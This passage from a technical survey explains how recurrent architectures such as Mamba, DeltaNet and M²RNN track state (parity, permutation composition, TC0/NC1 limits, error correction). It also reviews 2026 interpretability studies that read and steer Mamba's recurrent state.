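In principle, a rule like this can track any world with a finite number of states. A vector can have one slot for every possible combination of facts, with a 1 in the slot for the current combination and 0 everywhere else. The sentence "Mary walks to the garden" then acts as a matrix that moves the 1. If Mary was in the kitchen holding the football, the 1 moves to the slot where both are in the garden. If the ball was on the kitchen floor, the 1 moves to the slot where Mary is in the garden and the ball is still in the kitchen.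 But the number of slots grows very quickly with the number of facts, and computing an unrestricted matrix for every token would be far too slow. Practical layers therefore allow only matrices of a particular form, which determines what the layers can track.

### Parity

The simplest test is *parity*, in which the model tracks whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. A single number is enough for this. The model starts with $h_0 = 1$, multiplies the state by −1 whenever the input is 1, and leaves it unchanged when the input is 0. The state is then positive when the count is even and negative when it is odd. For the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, the state goes through −1, 1, 1, −1.

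An *eigenvalue* of a matrix $A$ is a number $\lambda$ for which some nonzero vector $v$ satisfies $Av = \lambda v$, so the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips that vector. In the parity example, the matrix is a single number, so its eigenvalue is that number, and the solution depends on it being −1.

Mamba does not allow this. Its transition matrix is diagonal, with positive entries no larger than 1, so each coordinate of its state follows $h_t = a h_{t-1} + b$ with $a > 0$. During a long run of 1s, $a$ and $b$ stay the same, and therefore

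$$h_{t+1} - h_t = a\,(h_t - h_{t-1}).$$

If the state rises at one step, it cannot fall at the next. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, it goes through 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 as it approaches 2. The correct answer alternates at every step, so the readout has to separate numbers that get closer and closer until the computer rounds them to the same value. With $a = 1$, the state counts the 1s, and the readout has to distinguish even numbers from odd ones, however large they get.

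Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, trained a one-layer Mamba on parity, but it did not learn the task on sequences of up to 60 inputs. A variant with negative entries did, and it was still at least 90 percent accurate on sequences of 1,000 inputs.

To count in threes, a model has to return its state to the starting point after three steps. It can do this by rotating the state by 120 degrees, but not by only changing its sign. The rotation has complex eigenvalues, which newer diagonal models such as Mamba-3 and AUSSM allow.

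### The delta rule

A diagonal matrix treats each coordinate separately, so it cannot exchange the contents of two coordinates. The *delta rule*, which the DeltaNet family of models uses, can. It began as a way to overwrite old values. Linear attention only ever adds to its memory. The delta rule first looks up what the memory holds under the new key and subtracts it. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, write it as

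$$H_t = H_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t \big(v_t - H_{t-1}^\top k_t\big)^\top = (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,H_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top,$$

where the key $k_t$ has length 1 and $H_{t-1}^\top k_t$ is the value currently stored under it. With $\beta_t = 0$ nothing happens. With $\beta_t = 1$ the new value replaces the old one. If the key stands for the football and the stored value for the kitchen, one such step can change the kitchen to the garden.

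The transition matrix is $I - \beta k k^\top$. Multiplying it by the key gives

$$(I - \beta k k^\top)\,k = k - \beta k = (1 - \beta)\,k,$$

while vectors perpendicular to $k$ stay as they are. One eigenvalue is therefore $1 - \beta$ and all the others are 1. In the original DeltaNet, $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1, so no eigenvalue is negative and parity remains out of reach. Letting $\beta$ go up to 2 lowers the smallest eigenvalue to −1.

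The same change makes swaps possible. Take the key $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, set $\beta = 2$ and write no new value:

$$I - 2kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix swaps the two rows of the state. With $\beta = 1$, the same key gives a matrix whose entries are all ½. That matrix replaces both rows with their average, so the state no longer distinguishes them.

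### Shuffling three objects or five

In *permutation composition*, a model reads a series of shuffles and has to report the objects' order after each one, as in a shell game. $S_3$ is the set of all 6 shuffles of three objects, and $S_5$ is the set of all 120 shuffles of five. Unlike in parity, the order of the inputs matters. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two objects and then the last two gives BCA, but swapping the last two first gives CAB.

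A delta step with $\beta = 2$ performs one swap. Moving three objects in a circle takes two swaps, and some shuffles of five objects take four. If each shuffle arrives as a single token, one DeltaNet layer has only one step to carry it out. A later model, DeltaProduct, therefore applies several delta steps per token.

Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Complex KDA*, found another way. They started from Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), whose transition matrix is $(I - \beta k k^\top)\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha)$. The diagonal part normally makes each coordinate fade at its own rate. If its entries can be negative, it can also reflect the state, and two reflections in a row make a rotation. With $k = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ and $\beta = 2$,

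$$(I - 2kk^\top)\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos 2\theta & -\sin 2\theta \\ \sin 2\theta & \cos 2\theta \end{pmatrix},$$

which turns the state by $2\theta$. An angle of 60 degrees gives the 120-degree turn for counting in threes.

Siems and colleagues prove that one such layer can track $S_3$, $S_4$ and $A_5$ (the 60 shuffles of five objects that take an even number of swaps). They also prove that one layer cannot track $S_5$ if its transitions never lengthen a vector and its state takes only finitely many values. Three layers are enough to track any finite set of shuffles.

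Training did not always find these solutions. On sequences of up to 32 shuffles, one-layer models with both extensions (negative gates and $\beta$ up to 2) learned $S_3$ and $S_4$ and carried on well beyond the training length, although accuracy on $S_4$ eventually declined. With only one extension, the score on long $S_3$ sequences was about 0.2, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that knows only whether the number of swaps is even or odd would get exactly that. It can rule out three of the six orders and guess among the rest, so it is right one time in three, and

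$$\frac{1/3 - 1/6}{1 - 1/6} = 0.2.$$

Standard training failed on $A_5$, but a smaller model learned the task when Siems and colleagues started it close to their hand-built solution.

### TC0, NC1 and the limit on diagonal models

The distinction between $S_3$ and $S_5$ matters because of a result about circuits. *TC0* is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input's length, and each gate can check whether at least a certain number of its inputs are on. Parity is in TC0 because these gates can count the 1s at once. *NC1* allows only simple gates with two inputs, but the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Everything in TC0 is also in NC1.

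Tracking $S_5$ is in NC1 because a circuit can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes ten rounds for 1,024 shuffles. In 1986 David Barrington proved that tracking $S_5$ is as hard as any problem in NC1, since every problem in NC1 can be rewritten as a sequence of shuffles of five objects. If TC0 circuits could track $S_5$, they could solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be the same. Tracking $S_3$ or $S_4$ with TC0 circuits would not imply that the classes are the same.

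Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M2RNN*, summarize earlier proofs that place both fixed-depth transformers and diagonal SSMs in TC0. For an SSM, the argument starts by writing out the recurrence from an empty state:

$$h_t = \sum_{j \le t} A(x_t)\,A(x_{t-1}) \cdots A(x_{j+1})\,B(x_j).$$

If the matrices are diagonal, each coordinate of the state is a sum of products of ordinary numbers. At limited precision, TC0 circuits can multiply and add long lists of numbers at a fixed depth, so they can compute the states for all steps in parallel. A transformer layer also processes all positions in parallel. Stacking a fixed number of layers of either kind still gives a circuit of fixed depth.

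The conclusion that neither can track $S_5$ at every length depends on TC0 and NC1 being different. This was widely believed but unproven when *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) made the argument for SSMs. If the two classes were equal, the argument would not establish any limit. It also doesn't apply to short sequences or to transformers that write out intermediate steps.

The argument does not apply to matrices that are not diagonal and change with the input, because their product depends on the order of multiplication and can represent a series of shuffles. This is how DeltaNet with $\beta$ up to 2 can be more expressive than both transformers and Mamba.

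Two diagonal layers can solve $S_3$, so the limit does not explain why so many models fail on it. Chung and colleagues describe one solution, following earlier work. The six shuffles of three objects behave like the ways of turning and flipping a triangle. The first layer tracks whether the triangle is face up, which is a parity problem. The second tracks its angle, which each turn changes by 120 degrees, in one direction if the triangle is face up and in the other if it is face down. For the inputs turn, flip, turn, the angle goes to 120 degrees, stays there, and returns to 0, so the result is the same as a single flip. Models with complex diagonal entries can represent this solution, but they rarely learn a solution that works on long sequences.

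### Errors that an affine update cannot correct

Chung and colleagues explain this failure by asking what happens to small errors in the state. Let $c_g$ be the vector that stands for the order $g$ of the objects, and consider a sequence of inputs that leaves every order unchanged, such as the same swap twice. If each update is affine, so is their combination, $F(h) = Ah + b$. A correct tracker must return every $c_g$ to itself. Subtracting the equations for two orders gives

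$$A\,(c_g - c_{g'}) = F(c_g) - F(c_{g'}) = c_g - c_{g'}.$$

So $A$ leaves all the differences between the vectors unchanged, along with every combination of those differences. Now suppose that the state has drifted from $c_g$ by a small error $\delta$ in one of these directions. Then

$$F(c_g + \delta) = c_g + A\delta = c_g + \delta,$$

and the error is still there in full. These are the directions in which an error can turn one order into another. An affine update that shrank the error would also shrink the distance between the orders.

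In the parity example, the correct states are 1 and −1. If rounding moves the state to 1.1, two more 1s in the input take it to −1.1 and back to 1.1. A nonlinear update can reduce such an error. The function $\tanh(3h)$ leaves two values, about 0.995 and −0.995, unchanged and moves nearby numbers toward them. Starting from 0.8, it gives 0.984 and then 0.995.

The theorem also holds when several vectors stand for the same order, provided the averages for different orders are distinct and the sequence preserves them. It assumes exact tracking, however, which trained networks only approximate. Chung and colleagues therefore add a small error $\eta_j$ at each step. Since nothing removes these errors, the total after $t$ repetitions of the sequence is

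$$e(t) = e(0) + \sum_{j=0}^{t-1} \eta_j.$$

If the errors tend to point the same way, the total grows in proportion to $t$.

Whether this matters depends on how far apart the orders are. Chung and colleagues measure the *spread* $R(t)$, the average distance between a state and the mean for its order, and the *separation* $M(t)$, the smallest distance between two such means. They take both distances after the model's final linear readout. The ratio is

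$$q(t) = \frac{R(t)}{M(t)}.$$

When $q$ is below ½, a state at the average distance from its own mean is still closer to that mean than to any other. If the separation is 1 and the spread grows by 0.001 per step, $q$ reaches ½ after 500 steps. So an affine model can work perfectly at the training length and still fail on longer sequences.

### Training to length 60, testing to length 1,000

To test this, Chung and colleagues trained models on parity, on counting in sixes and on $S_3$. They started with sequences of two inputs and doubled the length as the model improved, up to 60. They then tested each model on sequences of 100 to 1,000 inputs and recorded the greatest length at which it was at least 90 percent accurate. For every model, task and depth, they ran 81 combinations of settings and random seeds and reported the best.

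In the table, the first number in each cell is for a one-layer model and the second is for a two-layer model. A dash means the model did not learn the training lengths, and 60 means it passed no tests at longer lengths.

| Model | Update | Parity | Counting in sixes | $S_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | affine | – / 60 | – / 60 | – / – |
| Mamba-3 | affine | 200 / 300 | 100 / 100 | – / 60 |
| AUSSM | affine | 1,000 / – | 200 / 100 | – / – |
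| Simple AUSSM | affine | 300 / 400 | 100 / 100 | 60 / 100 |
| Mamba with negative entries | affine | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| Linear RNN | affine | – / 100 | – / 60 | – / – |
| Gated DeltaNet, KDA and Gated DeltaNet-2 (same results) | affine | 1,000 / 1,000 | – / 100 | – / 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | affine | 1,000 / 1,000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
| Token-gated RNN | affine | 1,000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 |
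| tanh RNN and state-gated RNN (same results) | nonlinear | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Transformer | attention | 60 / 60 | 60 / 60 | – / – |

Both nonlinear networks reached 1,000 in every test with every seed. One is the plain recurrent network with tanh, and the other has a gate that depends on the network's own state.

The token-gated RNN, which combines an unrestricted matrix with a gate that depends only on the input, lasted longest of the affine models on $S_3$. With two layers, its best seed reached 1,000 and the average over three seeds was 467. With one layer, it reached 500 at best and 367 on average. Gated DeltaProduct came next, reaching 400 with one layer. The two-layer result does not contradict the theorem, which strictly applies to one recurrent layer at a time. In a stack, the second layer's transitions depend on the first layer's output through nonlinear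 functions, so the stack as a whole is not affine.

Parity is a weak test of error correction because each 1 in the input flips the sign of an uncorrected error without enlarging it, and the two states are far enough apart to tolerate the error. If $k$ states are evenly spaced on a circle of radius $r$, neighbours are $2r\sin(\pi/k)$ apart. This distance is $2r$ for $k = 2$ but only $r$ for $k = 6$.

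Measurements inside the networks fit the theory fairly well. On $S_3$, the ratio $q$ stayed below ½ in the one-layer nonlinear networks. In Mamba and Mamba-3 it was above ½ from the start, while in the token-gated RNN and the Mamba with negative entries it started lower and rose. Across 107 training runs on $S_3$, the step at which $q$ crossed ½ predicted the greatest length the model could handle well (a correlation of 0.87 between their logarithms). The models usually kept working for a while after the crossing, and the median $q$ at the greatest length they passed was 0.97, so ½ is better treated as an early warning than as the point of failure.

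Chung and colleagues also added a little noise to the state at step 20 and tracked its size. By step 1,000, the tanh network had reduced the noise to about five millionths of its original size. The Mamba models reduced it too, but only because everything in their state fades, including the differences between orders. In the token-gated RNN, the noise had grown by a factor of about 400 billion by step 500, but the model still worked at that length because the separation between the orders had grown as well. How much an error matters therefore depends on its size relative to this separation, not just on how fast it shrinks.

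A nonlinear function helps only if it can shrink errors in particular directions. A one-layer network on $S_3$ reached length 1,000 with tanh, with ReLU, and with functions that take the larger or smaller of two numbers, but it did not learn the task with either of two functions that rescale the whole state vector at once.

### Recurrent designs in 2026

Current designs improve on older affine models without removing the problem. In the delta rule, $\beta$ controls both how much of the old value to erase and how much of the new one to write. Hatamizadeh and colleagues gave the two decisions separate gates, $b_t$ for erasing and $w_t$ for writing, each with its own value for every coordinate:

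$$H_t = \big(I - k_t (b_t \odot k_t)^\top\big)\,D_t H_{t-1} + k_t (w_t \odot v_t)^\top.$$

Here $\odot$ denotes coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, and $D_t$ is a diagonal matrix that makes old contents fade. This model, Gated DeltaNet-2, was trained on sequences of 128 shuffles and tested on sequences of 512.

| Model | $S_3$ | $S_4$ | $A_5$ | $S_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 16.7% | 4.2% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
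| Mamba-3 | 29.1% | 7.2% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| Gated DeltaNet, $\beta$ up to 2 | 45.0% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| KDA, $\beta$ up to 2 | 52.4% | 15.8% | 5.0% | 1.5% |
| Gated DeltaNet-2, erase gate up to 1 | 18.3% | 4.5% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Gated DeltaNet-2, erase gate up to 2 | 74.2% | 28.6% | 9.7% | 2.8% |

Gated DeltaNet-2 performed close to chance without negative eigenvalues. Allowing them let it outperform the other tested models on every task, though it still failed on $S_5$, scoring only 2.8 percent.

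The wider range made no consistent difference to ordinary language modelling. With 1.3 billion parameters, Gated DeltaNet-2 had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 15.90 on Wikipedia text with the standard range and 15.95 with the wider one. Siems and colleagues found a similar result at the same size, with Complex KDA averaging 54.06 percent on a set of language benchmarks and KDA 54.09 percent. The trained Complex KDA model did use negative gates and values of $\beta$ above 1, mostly in its first layers, but nobody has yet worked out what purpose they serve.

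A nonlinear update removes the theoretical obstacle to correcting errors. Mishra and colleagues combined one with the large matrix state of linear attention in a model called M²RNN:

$$Z_t = \tanh(H_{t-1}W + k_t v_t^\top), \qquad H_t = f_t H_{t-1} + (1 - f_t)\,Z_t.$$

The matrix $W$ is the same at every step, and $f_t$ is a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. After training on $S_3$ at length 128, M²RNN and the GRU, an older nonlinear network, were at least 99.5 percent accurate at every tested length up to 512. Gated DeltaProduct was nearly perfect up to length 256 and then got worse, and Gated DeltaNet did not learn the task.

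The drawback of M²RNN is that it trains slowly. Two affine updates in a row are equivalent to a single affine update, so a GPU can combine many of them in parallel. The tanh function prevents this, so the model has to process its training text one step at a time. Mishra and colleagues avoided most of the slowdown by using the layer sparingly. Replacing one recurrent layer in a hybrid model with M²RNN improved accuracy about as much as replacing all of them, and kept training speed within 6 percent of the original hybrid's.

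The largest controlled comparison in this group uses an affine update. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three quarters of the attention layers in the 7-billion-parameter transformer Olmo 3 with Gated DeltaNet layers that allow negative eigenvalues. The hybrid reached the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49 percent fewer training tokens. They also prove that hybrids can solve some problems related to running code that neither kind of layer can solve alone. But the replaced layers could attend only to a limited window of recent text, and the new layers differ from them in many ways. The efficiency gain is therefore good evidence for hybrids but much weaker evidence that better state tracking caused it.

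### State tracking from code traces

Most tests of permutation composition give a model the correct order after every shuffle during training, but text rarely provides this information. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) turned the task into next-token prediction by writing it as Python sessions. A line such as `a, b, c = b, a, c` shuffles the variables, and an occasional `print` reveals some of their values. The model has to track the shuffles to predict the printed values.

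Three models with 280 million parameters each were trained on 15,000 sessions with five variables. Each session had 8 to 64 commands, with a print after every one, two, four or eight commands. DeltaNet with $\beta$ up to 2 learned the task with all five random seeds and stayed accurate on longer sessions with rarer prints. DeltaNet with $\beta$ up to 1 and a transformer did not learn to track the variables. A pretrained transformer, Qwen3-0.6B, learned sequences of simple swaps when prints were frequent, but its accuracy dropped as the prints became rarer.

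This success on five variables is surprising, given that Gated DeltaNet-2 scored 2.8 percent on $S_5$. The format may explain some of the difference. A line of code spans many tokens, so the layer gets several updates per shuffle. The prints also give the model part of the true state, so it can replace values that have drifted.

Siems and colleagues then looked for the part of DeltaNet that tracks state. In layer 12, one head repeatedly set $\beta$ to about 2, as the theory of swaps predicts. They gradually reduced the range of $\beta$ in each head of that layer, one at a time. Accuracy fell sharply when they restricted this head and did not change when they restricted any other. The model therefore relies on this head's swaps for its answers.

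Real programs are often harder to follow because some actions are hidden. After `if random() < 0.5: a, b = b, a`, a reader can't tell from the code whether the swap happened. The model then needs a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possibility. When a printed value rules out some possibilities, the model has to set their probabilities to zero and divide the rest by their sum so that they add up to one again. This division is nonlinear. An affine model can leave it to the readout, but then the numbers in its state keep shrinking.

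Siems and colleagues give an example with three possible states. The program is in state 2 or 3, each with probability ½. A hidden event then moves it to state 1 half of the time, and a print reveals that this did not happen. The correct belief is again ½ and ½, but a model that doesn't divide the remaining probabilities by their sum holds ¼ and ¼, then ⅛ and ⅛ after the next round. After about 150 rounds, the values are too small to store as 32-bit numbers and become zero, so the belief is lost. A nonlinear network could have an advantage because it can do the division at every step.

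Storing a separate probability for each variable and position helps, because a print can then write a fresh 1 into the state. But if the prints always reveal the same variable, the entries for the others can shrink in the same way. These examples cover only constructed sequences and two ways of storing a belief, so an affine model might still learn a better way. The problem disappears if the program regularly prints all of its variables, because the model can then erase its old belief and restart from the values it just read.

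## How the state of Mamba models is read

Mamba's diagonal update limits which changes it can track, but a trained Mamba model still has to carry facts from earlier tokens to later ones. Researchers can look for those facts in the residual stream, which carries a vector for each token from layer to layer, as in a transformer. They can also look in the recurrent state $s_{\ell,t}$, which layer $\ell$ updates at each token $t$ and carries forward to the next. Each layer computes the input to its state from the residual stream, reads from the updated state, and adds a processed version of the result back to the stream. A short convolution before the update mixes each token with the few tokens before it, but over longer distances the state is the only direct route from one token to another.

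The state is also much larger than the residual stream vector. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) examines an 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model in which each layer's state has about a million numbers, while the residual stream vector has 4,096.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens turns a vector from the middle of a model into a ranked list of words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed it for transformers. They nudge the residual stream vector $h_{\ell,t}$ and measure how the final layer's vectors change, at the same token and at all later ones. For small nudges, a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes this effect. Averaging it over token positions and 1,000 texts gives one matrix per layer:

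$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \quad t' \ge t, \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The matrix $W_U$ is the model's output layer, which scores every word in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those the vector would, on average, make the model more likely to output, now or later. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ leaves the vector unchanged.

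For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues liken such words to the contents of a "global workspace", a term from theories of consciousness, though the measurements do not depend on this comparison. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the work with the same comparison.

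*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the average $J_\ell$ is exactly the slope of the best linear prediction of the model's average future output. Real activations are not Gaussian and real networks are not linear, and the errors from both grow with distance from the output. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Yan and colleagues also find that a small share of token pairs, many of them close together, dominates the average, so the lens favours words that the model might output soon.

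The lens is also limited for reading world states because it returns single-token words without indicating what they describe. If it showed "garden" at the end of sentence 3 in the football story, the list would not show whether this was Mary's location or the football's.

### A lens for the recurrent state

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, extended the method to Mamba by taking derivatives with respect to the state:

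$$J^s_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial Z}{\partial s_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

where $Z$ is the sum of the final layer's vectors over the current and later tokens. This full version includes effects that travel through the layer's later states. A second version keeps only the effects that pass through the layer's current output. Neither uses labelled examples, so the lens cannot learn to solve the test the way a powerful probe can.

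Wang and Reid tested the lens on prompts that require a known but unspoken concept. They recorded the concept's best rank in any layer and converted the ranks to a score between 0 and 1. A concept contributes 1 at rank 1, about 0.5 at rank 10, and nothing at rank 100 or worse. For a joint readout, they scaled the residual and state results to the same length and added them. The table gives the scores for a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters.

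| Task | Residual stream | State | Joint | State with shuffled coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop questions | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.021 |
| Multilingual mapping | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.056 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.164 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.049 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.022 |
| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.040 |

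Taking the best rank from 63 layers gives a concept many chances to appear by luck, but the shuffled control had the same chances and scored far lower. Adding a shuffled state to the residual readout lowered the multihop score from 0.475 to 0.431, so the joint readout benefits from the state's contents, not just from having a second vector. The state lens also beat the residual lens on five of the six tasks in Mamba-1, and on four or five of them in two versions of Mamba-3.

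### Seattle, May and the word lists

One of the multihop prompts is "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with", which Mamba-2 correctly continues with "Canada". At layer 28, the state lens ranks "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. "Seattle" is also readable in the residual stream at "Needle", but there it falls out of the top 100 in every layer during "its northern border" and returns to first place at the last token.

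The recurrent state seems to have carried information about the city across the gap, although the lens does not show the path it took. It is also unclear whether the model needed the city to answer the question. The question is about Washington State, and "Seattle" could have stayed readable just because it is closely associated with the Space Needle.

Another prompt asks for the number of the month whose birthstone is the emerald. Mamba-2 correctly answers 5, and the unspoken concept is "May". Here the pattern reverses, with "May" appearing in the residual stream near the end of the prompt but never entering the state lens's top 100. The model may compute the month only when the answer requires it, rather than storing it earlier. The state could also hold the month in a form that this lens doesn't detect.

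To measure persistence without picking examples, Wang and Reid gave the models lists of 80 words. At each of the last 20 words, they counted how many earlier list words were among the state lens's top five in at least one layer. The average was 7.5 for Mamba-1, 6.7 for Mamba-2 and 5.9 for Mamba-3. A different method, which breaks the lens output into a combination of word directions, gave 18.7 words for Mamba-1 and 18.6 for Mamba-2.

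These counts do not measure memory capacity. Wang and Reid did not ask the models to recall the words, and the count for Mamba-1 rose from 0.3 to 7.5 when they read all 63 layers instead of a few. The residual stream of Pythia, a transformer of similar size, held only 2.1 words by the first measure, but a transformer stores information about earlier tokens in the KV cache, which this test did not read. The lists also contain nothing that changes, so the results show that old words can remain readable but do not show that the state replaces "kitchen" with "garden" when somebody moves the ball.

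### Naming a concept and using it

To find out whether these directions affect the output, Wang and Reid replaced one concept with another. Let $a$ and $b$ be the unit directions for the old and new concepts, and let $x$ be the activation. An exchange swaps the two concepts' coordinates. With $d = b - a$, it computes

$$x' = x - 2\,\frac{d \cdot x}{d \cdot d}\,d,$$

which reverses the balance between the concepts. If the activation already leans towards the new concept, the exchange pushes it back towards the old one. Wang and Reid therefore proposed *sign-guarded steering*,

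$$x' = x + |x \cdot a|\,(b - a),$$

which always pushes from the old concept towards the new one.

In the naming test, the model had to name a member of a category. If it was going to answer "Canada", the edit might replace Canada with Brazil, and success meant that "Brazil" entered the five likeliest next words. The two-hop test required a further step. After an edit from Einstein to Newton in a question about Einstein's first name, the correct answer was "Isaac". The results for Mamba-2 were:

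| Where the edit applies | Naming, exchange | Naming, guarded | Two-hop, exchange | Two-hop, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 120 of 335 | 291 of 335 | 7 of 90 | 12 of 90 |
| State | 1 of 335 | 258 of 335 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 90 |
| Both | 114 of 335 | 333 of 335 | 7 of 90 | 6 of 90 |

Random directions of the same size never succeeded in the naming test when applied to the state, so the model responds to specific directions there. But the lens selects directions because they make the model more likely to say a word, so success at naming is partly built into the method. The two-hop test is more informative about whether the model can reason with the stored concept. On that test, editing the state did barely better than leaving it unedited, which met the criterion once.

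Many failed edits made the model say the new concept itself, such as "Newton" instead of "Isaac". This was clearest in Mamba-3. Guarded edits to its state alone gave the right two-hop answer in 16 of 90 cases. Editing the residual stream as well reduced this to zero, and the model named the new concept in 74 cases. In one example, replacing an elephant with a snake in the state alone produced the requested answer, "tongue", while editing both produced "snake".

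The failures do not show that recurrent models are worse at using stored concepts, because Mamba-2 answered only 25 of the 90 questions correctly before any edit, and exchange worked on only 5 of 90 in Pythia. Gurnee and colleagues used different prompts and the much more capable Claude models, and 54 to 70 percent of their two-hop swaps succeeded. For example, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer for the number of legs from 8 to 6.

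Removing concepts gave no evidence that Mamba-2 depends on them either. Wang and Reid removed up to ten of the strongest lens directions from the state at each token, in all 33 middle layers, and the model still gave all 37 answers it had originally got right. The model may have other copies of the information, or it may not use these directions for such answers.

### Why probes on Mamba-130M failed

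A study of a much smaller model seems to contradict the finding that the state is readable. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, ran Mamba-130M on whole sentences and trained a small classifier on the final recurrent state. The state vectors for ten sentences on unrelated topics pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the classifier labeled all 1,043 validation sentences grammatical, including the 322 that were not. Its Matthews correlation with the correct labels was 0 for all three random seeds.

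Wagh and Singh had shortened the state first. Each channel of Mamba-130M's state has 16 numbers, and they averaged these into one. The model combines them with weights that depend on the current token:

$$y_d = \sum_{n=1}^{16} C_n h_{d,n}.$$

Averaging a channel's 16 numbers is the same as giving each a weight of 1/16. If a channel had only two numbers, and one sentence left (3, 1) there while another left (1, 3), the average would be 2 for both. A readout with weights 1 and 0 would return 3 for the first sentence and 1 for the second.

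Model size alone cannot explain the collapse, because Wagh and Singh got much better results from the same model when they used its outputs after the learned readout. These outputs scored 0.246 to 0.253 on CoLA, close to the 0.265 from one of the two readouts they tried on RoBERTa, a transformer of similar size. The outputs also contain information about the current token, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging.

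High cosine similarity is not a sufficient explanation either. The vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a similarity of 0.9998, but a linear probe can separate them using the second coordinate. In a test on 1,500 sentence pairs, the outputs that scored 0.246 on CoLA had an average similarity of 0.9999, higher than the averaged state's 0.9992. The averaged state also reached 79.0 percent accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative in a single run, so it must have differed between sentences in some useful way. Wagh and Singh suggest that Mamba's weights push every sentence's state in the same direction, but they did not test this.

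Results from larger models also suggest that the readout caused the collapse. When Wang and Reid shuffled the state's coordinates but kept every value, the multihop score fell from 0.557 to 0.021. Yarden and colleagues flattened the full state into one vector, and linear probes could recover from it which of 20 professions belonged to a named person. Averaging is therefore the most likely cause of the collapse, but this is an inference, because none of these studies compared a full and an averaged state in the same model, and judging grammar is a different task from recovering a word. Model size could still contribute.

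### A table of overlapping pairs

A raw state can also look meaningless even when it holds precise information. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) studied small Mamba models trained to remember pairs. After a sequence such as "A 6 B 3 C 7", the input "B" should produce "3".

In the mechanism they describe, the convolution first puts each token together with the one before it, so that "3" arrives with "B". The layer then stores the pair as linear attention does, by adding the product of a value vector $v$ and a key vector $k$ to its state $M$. For a query $q$, the readout is

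$$Mq = \sum_n v_n\,(k_n \cdot q).$$

If the key vectors were all perpendicular, only the matching pair would contribute, but that would require as many dimensions as there are words. Smaller models use vectors that are only nearly perpendicular, so each of the other pairs adds a little noise.

Koren and colleagues liken the state of a trained model to a hash table, which stores items at scrambled addresses. The state looked random, but projecting it onto the vocabulary with the model's own weights revealed the table of keys and values. These were one-layer models trained for this task, so a readable state does not require a large model.

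They also derived how often a simplified Mamba without nonlinear functions should recall the right value. With $N_f$ pairs, a vocabulary of $V$ words, an embedding of size $D$ and $N$ state numbers per channel, the probability for a single query is approximately

$$p \approx \Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{N_f + N}} - \sqrt{2\log V}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $V = 1{,}024$, $D = 64$ and $N = 16$, the formula gives 97 percent for 16 pairs and 44 percent for 64. Trained models followed the predicted curve closely, and full Mamba models did so after an adjustment to one constant. Koren and colleagues also prove that any model with a fixed-size state needs memory that grows at least in proportion to $N_f \log V$, so a cleverer way of storing the pairs could not avoid this growth.

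The simplified model failed completely without the convolution. In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, Boesch and Wee (2026) measured the contribution of a convolution with the state size held at 1,024 numbers. With 32 pairs to remember, adding one raised a small Mamba-2's accuracy from 15.1 to 59.2 percent and a gated delta-rule model's from 51.8 to 98.3 percent. The delta-rule model reached 87.0 percent without a convolution when they tuned its learning rate, so part of its gain from the convolution came from easier training.

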